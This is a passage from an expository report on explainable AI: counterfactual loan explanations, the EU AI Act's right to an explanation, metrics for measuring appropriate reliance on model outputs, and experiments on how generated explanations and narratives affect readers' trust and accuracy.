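The second letter is probably more useful to the applicant. If her debt and savings matched those of people who narrowly passed, she would gain 40 points and reach exactly 200. The first letter points to a credit record that could take years to improve.

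A lender could instead use a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would reverse the decision. If the debt factor can earn up to 80 points, the applicant could reverse the decision by paying off enough debt to earn 75, so the letter might mention only debt. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but it isn't clear that this one would qualify.

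Counterfactual advice can also fail when someone follows it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000, so she plans to earn $5,000 more a year and save it for two years. By then she will be 34 with a higher income, and a complicated model might refuse that combination of age, income and balance. It might even approve a balance of $14,000 and refuse a larger one.

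Günther and colleagues therefore want the provider to state when the advice holds. Their sample card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that any larger amount will also work and that housing makes no difference. However, the advice may fail if the applicant opens a checking account or changes jobs. The warning about the checking account is also useful because it reveals an odd feature of the model that an applicant or regulator might want to question.

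### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets these conditions:

- The decision relied on a high-risk system of a kind listed in Annex III of the Act, with one category excepted.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
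- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 doesn't require attributions or an error rate, and it applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the right.

This last condition matters for loans. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 doesn't apply to consumer credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation that covers the logic of any automated processing and its effect on the credit assessment. But Günther and colleagues think a refused applicant can sometimes rely on Article 86. Górski's reading fits the text better, although the words "to the extent" may let Article 86 fill gaps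 in the directive.

It is also unclear how specific an explanation has to be. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has similar wording about the logic of automated decisions, and Górski describes conflicting interpretations. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights of the factors across all cases. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice thought people should also learn the reasons for their own result. The applicant with 160 points might learn from general weights that payment history matters most overall, but not that her debts were unusually high for someone close to approval.

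The starting date of Article 86 is also open to argument. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, moving the main requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did this by changing the start date of Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment did not change it. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since then.

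But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore takes the right to apply in practice only from the later date. The Omnibus's treatment of older systems supports this view. The Act will generally cover high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that keeps an old system unchanged might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 even in 2028.

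### Advocacy and the chance to object

A lender writes a refusal letter after deciding to refuse. The writer looks for reasons that support the refusal and leaves out those against it, unless the report is designed to give both sides. The applicant with 160 points did better than average on time in her job, but neither letter would mention it. The lender could also choose whichever baseline gives the less awkward reasons. Because a justification gathers support for a conclusion already reached, its persuasiveness is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

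Language models make it easier to write reports that argue for a decision or a choice of model. For example, SHAP narratives written by a language model cited past challenges as a risk for students who had never failed a class.

Górski accepts that how people reach a decision differs from how they justify it, but he thinks the public needs the justification. A judge has to present the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired. Nor can a judge simply report that an expert has settled the matter. Górski thinks a bank that uses a credit score should justify its decisions in the same way, because applicants can't do much with weights and formulas.

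The comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge who can't find good reasons for a ruling may reconsider it, and a higher court can overturn it, but a model's output stays the same whether or not the letter is convincing. The letter is therefore a safeguard only if it helps someone else reverse the decision.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision. A loan applicant who is refused without reasons doesn't know what to challenge. If she learns that debt was a main reason, she can point out that the lender counted a loan she has repaid. If she learns that her age counted against her, she can ask whether that was lawful.

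This works only if the reasons are faithful to the model. If the letter cites savings but debt caused the refusal, correcting the savings record will not change the decision. This is why the US rule that reasons must describe the factors actually scored is valuable, even though the worked example shows that it leaves lenders some choice.

The applicant also needs someone who can change the outcome. The GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest a decision, but *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that these rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that condition broadly. Górski explains that a credit score from an outside agency can count as the decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

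Applicants' objections can correct some of a model's errors because applicants know things the lender doesn't, such as that a debt is outdated or an account is missing. They are much less able to tell whether the model has misjudged their chance of repaying from correct facts. People whom the model wrongly approves have little reason to object, so a lender that relies on complaints to find errors will hear almost entirely about refusals.

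## Measuring whether readers rely on a model appropriately

To test whether a report helps people notice wrong outputs, researchers need cases with known answers, a record of what each reader did with each output, and a comparison group that sees the same outputs without the report. Even then, the conclusion can depend on which measure they calculate from the records.

### Higher accuracy with worse discrimination

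Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and 80 are right. A reader accepts or rejects each one, and rejecting it means choosing the other answer. Without a report, the reader accepts 60 of the right predictions and 8 of the wrong ones. With a report, the reader accepts 72 of the right predictions and 14 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|---|
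| Agreement | Accepted ÷ all predictions | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy of decisions | (Right accepted + wrong rejected) ÷ all predictions | 72% | 78% |
| Acceptance of right predictions | Right accepted ÷ all right | 75% | 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong predictions | Wrong accepted ÷ all wrong | 40% | 70% |
| Gap between the acceptance rates | Right rate − wrong rate | 35 points | 20 points |

Researchers sometimes call the acceptance rate for wrong predictions "false trust", although it measures behaviour rather than an attitude. Here it rises by 30 points, twice as much as the rate for right predictions. Accuracy still improves because the model is right on 80 predictions and wrong on only 20. Accepting more of the right predictions adds 12 correct decisions, while accepting more of the wrong ones loses 6.

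Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give a formula for the accuracy to expect from someone who can't tell right predictions from wrong ones at all:

expected accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) × A

Here a is the model's accuracy and A is the share of predictions the person accepts. With a = 0.8, the formula gives 60.8% for a reader who accepts 68% of predictions and 71.6% for one who accepts 86%. Accepting more predictions at random would have added 10.8 percentage points, but the reader with the report gained only 6.

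Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for reliance quality, which shows where a person's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible for the number of predictions they accepted. In this example, the score equals the number of correct rejections divided by the maximum possible. Without the report, the reader correctly rejected 12 predictions out of a possible 20, for a score of 0.60. With it, the reader rejected only 14 predictions, so at most 14 rejections could be correct, and 6 were, for a score of 0.43.

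Part of this fall comes from how the score is calculated, since a guessing reader's score would also fall, from 0.32 to 0.20. The gap between acceptance rates has a similar weakness, because it has to shrink as both rates approach 100%. A measure from signal detection theory, d′, allows for this by converting each acceptance rate to a position on a bell curve and taking the difference (d′ = z(right rate) − z(wrong rate)). By this measure, discrimination falls from 0.93 to 0.76, so the report does make it worse, but by less than the gap's drop from 35 points to 20 suggests.

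The report's value depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. It prevents 12 wrongful rejections and causes 6 wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong prediction is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. Its value also depends on the model staying accurate. If the acceptance rates stay the same, the report lowers the reader's accuracy once fewer than two-thirds of the predictions are right. With or without the report, the reader would have done better by accepting every prediction, which gives 80 correct decisions.

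*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern in a real experiment. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the researchers found no measurable difference between the explanations' effects on following correct and incorrect advice. They warn against taking the improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

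### Deciding before and after seeing the output

The 60 right predictions that the reader accepted include some that the reader would have got right alone. To separate these from real cases of reliance, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a judge-advisor design. The person (the judge) decides alone, then sees the model's output (the advice) and decides again. In a concurrent design, the person sees the case and the output together and decides only once.

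If the person's first decision matches the output, nobody can observe whether they relied on the model or on themselves, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. When the two differ on a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes:

| First decision | Model's output | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
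| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |

Two ratios summarise them:

relative AI reliance = switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the model right

relative self-reliance = kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the model wrong

Suppose the reader of the 100 predictions first answers without seeing them, and agrees with 40 of the right predictions and 5 of the wrong ones. The reader keeps those 45 answers after seeing the predictions. In the remaining 55 cases, only the model is right in 40 and only the reader is right in 15.

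| Measure | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 20/40 = 50% | 32/40 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 12/15 = 80% | 6/15 = 40% |

Researchers have to read relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance together, because someone who always switched to the model's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If a study measured only relative AI reliance, this report would look like a success.

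Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the model together do better than either alone. If people don't change answers that already match the model's, the pair beats the model only when the person keeps a right answer against a wrong output more often than they reject a right output. In the example, these numbers are 12 and 20 without the report, and 6 and 8 with it, so the pair does worse than the model both times. In a small study, a person can also beat the model by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a model is right on 7 of 10 cases, someone who accepts 7 of its outputs at random has an 18.3% chance of beating it.

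The choice of cases also affects the results. Schemmer and colleagues' participants judged 16 hotel reviews, and the model's advice was wrong for half of them, although the model was 86% accurate overall. Including so many errors makes relative self-reliance easier to measure, but it also means that participants' accuracy in the experiment doesn't predict their accuracy with the model in ordinary use.

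For numerical forecasts, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the model's figure:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's forecast − first estimate|

A householder who first expects to use 175 kWh, sees the forecast of 195 and settles on 185 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. This change brings the estimate closer to actual use if the household uses 240 kWh, but further from it if the household uses 160.

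### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

All of these measures score reliance with hindsight. A reader who is 60% sure of their own answer and knows that the model is right in 90% of similar cases should follow the model. But whenever the model turns out to be wrong, that decision counts as overreliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right, given the available information, and follows whichever is more likely to be right.

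Their method needs four scores, shown here as correct decisions in the 100-prediction example:

| Score | Meaning | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the person or always follow the model, whichever is better overall | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark | Make the ideal choice in every case | 95 | 95 |
| Constrained benchmark | Follow the model as often as the reader did, but in the best cases | 78 | 94 |
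| Actual performance | What the reader achieved | 72 | 78 |

The benchmark is 95 because the reader and the model give the same wrong answer in 5 cases. They disagreed in 55 cases, and the model was right in 40 of those. Without the report, the reader followed the model in 23 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it exactly 23 times would choose only correct predictions but would have to reject the other 17, so the constrained benchmark is 78. With the report, the reader followed the model 41 times. An ideal decision-maker would then have to follow all 40 correct predictions and one wrong one, so the constrained benchmark is 94.

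Guo and colleagues then divide the shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The report cuts reliance loss from 17/15 to 1/15 but raises discrimination loss from 6/15 to 16/15. The reader now follows the model about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Telling them the model's overall accuracy would do little to fix this, because they need to know which predictions are likely to be wrong.

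Some of the rise in discrimination loss comes from how mistakes are classified. Many mistakes count as reliance loss when the reader follows the model too rarely, but nearly all the remaining ones count as discrimination loss once the reader follows it at the right rate. Even if the reader chose at random, discrimination loss would grow from about 13 decisions to 20. The benchmark of 95 is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the available information reveals who is right in every disagreement. Nobody could reach it if nothing in the cases revealed the errors.

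Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations had caused overreliance. The new analysis confirmed that people followed the model more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following the model on the wrong questions caused most of the loss in performance. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations could include information about when the model tends to be right.

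They also found that deciding before seeing a model's output can change the behaviour researchers want to measure. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in an image-classification study, where deciding first brought the acceptance rate closer to the model's accuracy but worsened the quality of reliance. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would follow a model whose output they saw immediately.

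### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Accepting a prediction is a yes-or-no act, but a reader can accept one output with near certainty and another with serious doubts. To measure this, researchers can ask how likely each output is to be right, group the outputs by the answer, and compare each group's stated confidence with the share that was right:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average confidence in group k − share right in group k|

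Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k and N is the total. Suppose another reader of the 100 predictions is 90% confident in 60 of them and 65% confident in the other 40. If 54 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 are right, the calibration error is zero. After reading a report, the reader is 95% confident in 80 predictions, of which 68 are right, and 70% confident in the other 20, of which 12 are right. Both confidence levels are now 10 points too high, so the calibration error is 10 points.

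A question about readers' confidence has to ask for a probability. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which can show whether confidence rose but not whether it matched accuracy. The question also has to make clear whether people are rating the model's output or their own final decision.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions, because people may not act on the probabilities they give. Someone who gives a 65% chance that an output is right may still reject it. In the re-arrest experiment, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, and no single rule linked the two.

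### Why questionnaires can't replace these measures

Questionnaires are easier to run than experiments with known answers, but they can miss a change in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was similar with explanations (4.40) and without them (4.45), but relative AI reliance was higher with explanations (38.9%) than without them (29.6%). Relative self-reliance didn't differ significantly.

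A trust score also doesn't distinguish good reliance from bad. Participants who trusted the model more had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance, so they accepted more useful advice but also gave up more of their own right answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's answers about how far they would rely on the system explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Even if those answers had predicted this perfectly, they would have predicted only agreement, and in the 100-prediction example agreement rises while discrimination gets worse.

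A report that persuades readers to check the evidence may even receive lower ratings. The same study found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the system, while those who used its explanations reported relying more. Asking readers whether an explanation is clear can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on incorrect recommendations.

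Questionnaires can still help explain behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A researcher who saw only that someone accepted an output wouldn't know why.

### What 22 studies measured

Raees and Papangelis chose the 22 studies in their April 2026 review from 729 search results, keeping only those that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They identify three views of the concept:

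| View | Studies | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | The model's output and the final decision |
| Appropriateness | 10 | The first decision, the output and the final decision, where the first two differ |
| Dominance | 2 | The same three, to see whether the model's influence helped or harmed |

The appropriateness view is the one that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. The dominance view uses odds ratios, which Casolin and colleagues set out. One of them, called automation bias, compares right answers that people abandoned for a wrong output (D) with right answers that they kept (K), where N is the number of cases:

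automation bias = [D / (N − D)] ÷ [K / (N − K)]

The ratio for wrong outputs rises from 0.23 to 1.55 in the 100-prediction example. A value above 1 means that people switched to the model's wrong outputs more often than they refused them. A matching ratio for algorithmic aversion divides the number of right outputs that people refused by the number they switched to. It falls from 1.00 to 0.18, which is an improvement.

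Studies can use the same word for quantities that differ greatly. These three calculations of overreliance all describe the same reader:

| Definition of overreliance | Without report | With report |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Right first answers abandoned ÷ right first answers that met a wrong output | 3/15 = 20% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Right first answers abandoned ÷ all first disagreements | 3/55 = 5% | 9/55 = 16% |

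The first definition follows the traditional view and includes 5 mistakes that the reader had already made alone. The second is 100% minus relative self-reliance. The third, the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, gives low figures because the output is right in most of the disagreements. Anyone comparing two studies therefore needs the counts as well as the percentages.

Across the review, interventions had positive effects on appropriate reliance in 7 studies, negative effects in 5 and no explicit effect in 6. Those with positive effects included second opinions and designs that made people think before accepting advice. Feature-based explanations, which include SHAP, were among those with no explicit effect. Some of the negative effects came from difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the model, which aren't aids to the reader, so the counts don't measure how often explanations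 help. They also don't account for the size of each effect.

Twenty of the studies tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI systems. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct answer, which the formulas require. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. A reader who keeps the correct part of an answer and discards the rest doesn't fit any of the four outcomes in the judge-advisor design.

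## What experiments find when people read generated explanations

Some experiments on generated explanations only ask readers how well they understand a model and how much they trust it. Others record whether readers follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. The explanations look much better in experiments that rely only on readers' own reports.

### Adding a text to a chart

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts that explain machine-learning models. The charts were made with methods such as SHAP and LIME and covered subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images. Some participants saw all seven charts without texts first, and others started with the texts. After each chart, they rated on a five-point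 scale whether they understood how the model works and whether they trusted its prediction.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43) |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33) |

Both averages rose in all seven scenarios. An earlier run with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o found slightly larger increases. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every attention check, but the results for those 75 were almost the same.

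Truss and colleagues describe no comparison between correct and wrong predictions, so their study can't show whether the texts improved calibration. Three of the seven charts described a model's overall behaviour, such as how its forecasts of bike rentals depend on each feature, rather than an individual prediction. Participants still rated their trust in "the model's prediction" for these charts, and the increase was the same as for charts about individual cases. That increase can't have been a response to signs that a particular prediction was right.

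The texts also added information that wasn't in the charts, because the prompt asked the language model to include accuracy improvements from the studies that had supplied them. Next to the circuit-board heatmap, for example, participants read that such heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93.0% of defects instead of 82.0%. These figures are a reasonable ground for trusting the system more in general, but they don't show whether a particular heatmap highlights the right component. Perceived understanding rose most in this scenario, by 0.53 points, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the performance figures from that of the explanation.

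Truss and colleagues also examined whether people trusted the models more because they felt they understood them better. In their statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 points of the increase in trust, nearly all of it. But participants rated understanding and trust together, and nobody tested what they had understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts could have produced this pattern by teaching people something or by giving them an illusion of understanding.

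One reason for caution is that participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with a text, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The texts had six parts, so either they saved people a lot of time on the charts or many people only skimmed them. People who rarely used explanation tools reported the largest gains, but this could be because beginners have the most to learn or because they are the easiest to impress.

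### Explainability and trust across 90 studies

The small increase in trust fits the earlier literature. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The two therefore share about 4% of their variation. The paper's abstract describes the relationship as moderate, but its results section describes it as weak, which is more accurate and fits the paper's own thresholds.

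The narrow interval applies only to the average. Results vary widely between studies, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Given the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, so a designer can't assume that a particular explanation will raise trust.

Correlation also doesn't establish causation. Someone who likes a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly, even if neither affects the other. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used interviews or observation. Twenty-five of the studies presented explanations as narratives, but the paper gives no separate result for those, and it focuses on systems other than generative AI.

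Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that trust is calibrated. Atf and Lewis discuss an experiment in which a model assessed claims about COVID-19, and explanations raised trust in the model's predictions more for false claims than for true ones. They take this as a sign that explanations may encourage reliance on incorrect information, but the result doesn't show this, because a model that labels a false claim as false is right. Whether the extra trust was a mistake depends on how often the model labelled the claims correctly.

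### The same facts with and without a story

Truss and colleagues compared giving people a text with giving them none, so their result doesn't show whether a story works better than a plain account. The XAIstories surveys have a similar limitation, because the stories also contained summaries and background knowledge that the charts lacked.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) designed a closer comparison. Their system, CoNS-Explorer, explains causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. One graph connects private tutoring with test scores, partly through independent study, sleep and anxiety. Another shows how interest rates affect inflation and unemployment.

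The system records every relationship, direction and number in a fact ledger, then generates two texts from it. The direct text describes the variables and their effects. The story adds a fictional character with a practical goal and a sequence of events that follows the recorded directions. Automatic rules check both texts for wrong numbers, reversed directions and unsupported causal claims, and researchers read the stories before use. The two texts in each pair differed in length by less than 10%, but they also differed in wording and emphasis, so the experiment compares two complete ways of writing and does not isolate the effect of a plot.

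Deng and colleagues gave the direct texts to 120 people and the stories to another 120. Everyone also saw the graphs and answered the same six questions. Readers of the direct texts got 87.9% right and readers of the stories 91.5%. The researchers analysed this difference in more than one way:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for stories | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Primary, the effect on an individual reader | 1.55 | 0.34 to 7.10 |
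| Secondary, the average effect across all readers | 1.89 | 1.02 to 3.48 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the stories. A reader with an 88% chance of a right answer has odds of 88 to 12, or about 7.3. Multiplying these odds by 1.55 gives 11.4, or a 92% chance. The same reader's chance would be 71% at the lower end of the primary interval and 98% at the upper end. The result is compatible with stories being much worse, much better or no different.

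The secondary estimate is barely statistically significant, with an interval that begins at 1.02, and it deserves little weight by itself. Deng and colleagues had chosen the other model for their main test, and they state in their appendix that the secondary analysis does not replace it. A simple comparison of total scores (5.49 out of 6 for stories and 5.28 for direct texts) wasn't significant either, so relying on the one favourable analysis would be a small example of the "garden of forking paths".

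The odds ratio for an individual also shows a smaller effect than the average across a varied population, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in models of this kind. This suggests that the estimates are unstable, probably because the questions were too easy. More than three-quarters of the participants answered all six correctly, which left few mistakes to compare.

Stories seemed most useful for two questions about what happens when an analyst holds an intermediate factor constant. For example, if tutoring raises scores partly by encouraging independent study, then holding study time constant removes that part of tutoring's effect. In the secondary analysis, stories had an advantage of 9 percentage points on these questions, with an interval from 3 to 15, but the primary model's estimate was again uncertain. Stories might well help people keep track of such a chain because they follow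 one event to the next. With only two questions, though, the result is too weak to build on and would need testing in another experiment.

Stories had a clearer effect on readers' sense of being present in the scenario, which rose from 5.22 to 5.77 on a seven-point scale. Trust in the model was slightly lower with stories, at 5.57 compared with 5.73, although that difference could be chance. A more immersive text evidently doesn't have to raise trust. Trust did rise in the study by Truss and colleagues, possibly because one condition there had no written explanation, whereas both groups in this experiment had a full one.

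Deng and colleagues then watched 24 other people use the graphs and both texts however they liked. Twenty used the direct text to check a direction, a condition or a step in the reasoning. Nearly all used the stories or saw some value in them for unfamiliar subjects, but seven found the characters or plot distracting. One participant complained that the story "brings in other information about the situation that isn't necessary". A report could reasonably start with the direct text and offer the story to readers who want it.

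The experiment tested whether people understood information that researchers had already checked. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept a prediction that might be wrong.

### Early evidence on decisions

Researchers studied such decisions before language models wrote the explanations. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. This fits the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, which attributed most of the loss to people following the model on the wrong questions.

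*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better with AI assistance, but that adding explanations to predictions brought no further improvement. Truss and colleagues say that what appears to be the same meta-analysis found that explanations improved performance. Both descriptions could be correct if the first compares explained predictions with predictions alone and the second compares them with no assistance. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a prediction, whether or not it is explained. Explained predictions then beat no assistance by 10 points, but the whole gain comes from the prediction.

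*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

### Neutral and persuasive narratives

Marusich and colleagues divided 320 participants into four groups of 80 for an experiment on students' results and people's incomes. One group saw only GPT-4o's predictions. The other three also read narratives, with a different style for each group. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

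| Group | Instruction for the narrative | Reliance compared with prediction alone | Participants who beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | None | | 30.0% |
| Neutral | Give an explanation | Higher | 31.2% |
| Mildly persuasive | Use a persuasive style | Possibly higher | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive | Use propaganda and logical fallacies | No clear increase | 23.8% |

Only the neutral narratives raised reliance by a statistically significant amount, and accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups. The researchers had expected more persuasive narratives to raise reliance and lower accuracy. The extreme narratives may have been too exaggerated for people to take seriously. For example, one introduces a 28-year-old manager as "a beacon of success and prosperity in the land of opportunity".

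The neutral narratives still argued for the prediction that GPT-4o had already made. GPT-4o predicted that the same manager earned more than $108,000 a year, although she worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral text is calmer than the propaganda and mentions her short hours. But it immediately explains them away by pointing out that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, although nothing in her record mentioned a bonus.

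It may seem odd that people followed a fairly accurate model more often without becoming more accurate themselves. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If acceptance rises by 5 percentage points for both correct and wrong predictions, the expected gain in accuracy is only 2 points:

change in accuracy = (0.7 × 5) − (0.3 × 5) = 2

An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain that small, or there may have been no gain. When Marusich and colleagues separated correct predictions from wrong ones, they found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and more in some groups. The harm would cancel the benefit if reliance on wrong predictions rose more than about twice as much as reliance on correct ones.

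That split deserves less weight than the main results because the researchers hadn't planned it and present it in a chart without testing the difference. Chance could also explain why smaller shares of people beat GPT-4o after reading persuasive narratives. The planned analysis of confidence is more relevant to calibration. Participants rated their confidence in each decision, and the narratives made no clear difference to how closely that confidence followed their accuracy.

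People who read neutral narratives followed GPT-4o more often even though they saw the correct answer after every decision and so had a chance to learn when it made mistakes. Still, a text based on SHAP values might affect readers differently from GPT-4o's reasons for its own predictions, particularly if it included the factors that counted against the prediction.

### Letting readers ask questions

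A fixed narrative may leave out what a particular reader wants to know. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps. In the experiment, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

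One group used a dashboard that presented the explanations under separate tabs. Another used a simple chat interface with prepared questions to choose from, and a third used a version of it that steered people towards the features they had considered most important. The last group asked questions in their own words, and an agent built on GPT-4 answered them.

The table gives each group's averages, including relative AI reliance (useful advice accepted) and relative self-reliance (correct first answers kept against wrong advice):

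| Group | Agreement with the model | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Simple chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Chat with steering | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every form of explanation made people give up more of their own correct answers. With the agent, they kept only 11% of those answers, significantly fewer than with the dashboard. Only the simple chat significantly increased relative AI reliance, meaning people's acceptance of useful advice, compared with advice alone. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than someone who always followed the model would have.

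People who used the agent overrelied the most, yet they tended to report slightly less trust than people who used the other explanation interfaces, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. They also spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for people who received advice alone, so rushing doesn't explain their overreliance.

He and colleagues report that the agent's users also understood the model's features less well. They compared the three features that people considered most important for their own decisions with the model's SHAP ranking. A low score could mean that someone misunderstood the model or that they understood it and disagreed, so the score is weaker evidence than the decisions themselves.

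The evidence from people's decisions is also limited. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, and relative self-reliance counts only those the person had first judged correctly, so individual scores varied widely. He and colleagues also added the agent as a follow-up after registering their plans for the other groups. The drop in self-reliance across all the explanation groups is a firmer finding than the agent's especially poor result, which needs to be replicated, preferably with a current language model.

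### Explaining advice based on photos and data

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows more clearly how explanations can raise accuracy without helping people recognise errors. Its 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. They saw each car's photos, technical data and asking price, along with advice from GPT-5.1. Three car experts supplied the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

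Half of the participants received explanations of the advice. Half also saw the separate judgments that GPT-5.1 had made from the photos alone and from the data alone. This produced four groups of 60:

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
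| Overall and separate judgments | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall and separate judgments, all with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Adding an explanation to the overall advice made people about 4 percentage points more likely to accept it, whether it was correct or wrong. Because the advice was correct three times as often as it was wrong, this alone would raise accuracy by about 2 points, close to the observed gain of 2.1. The gain therefore doesn't show that people got better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

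The result looks more favourable in the groups that also saw separate judgments, where explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by about 5 points and of wrong advice by only 1. But the two effects didn't differ measurably overall. The sample was too small to rule out a modest improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

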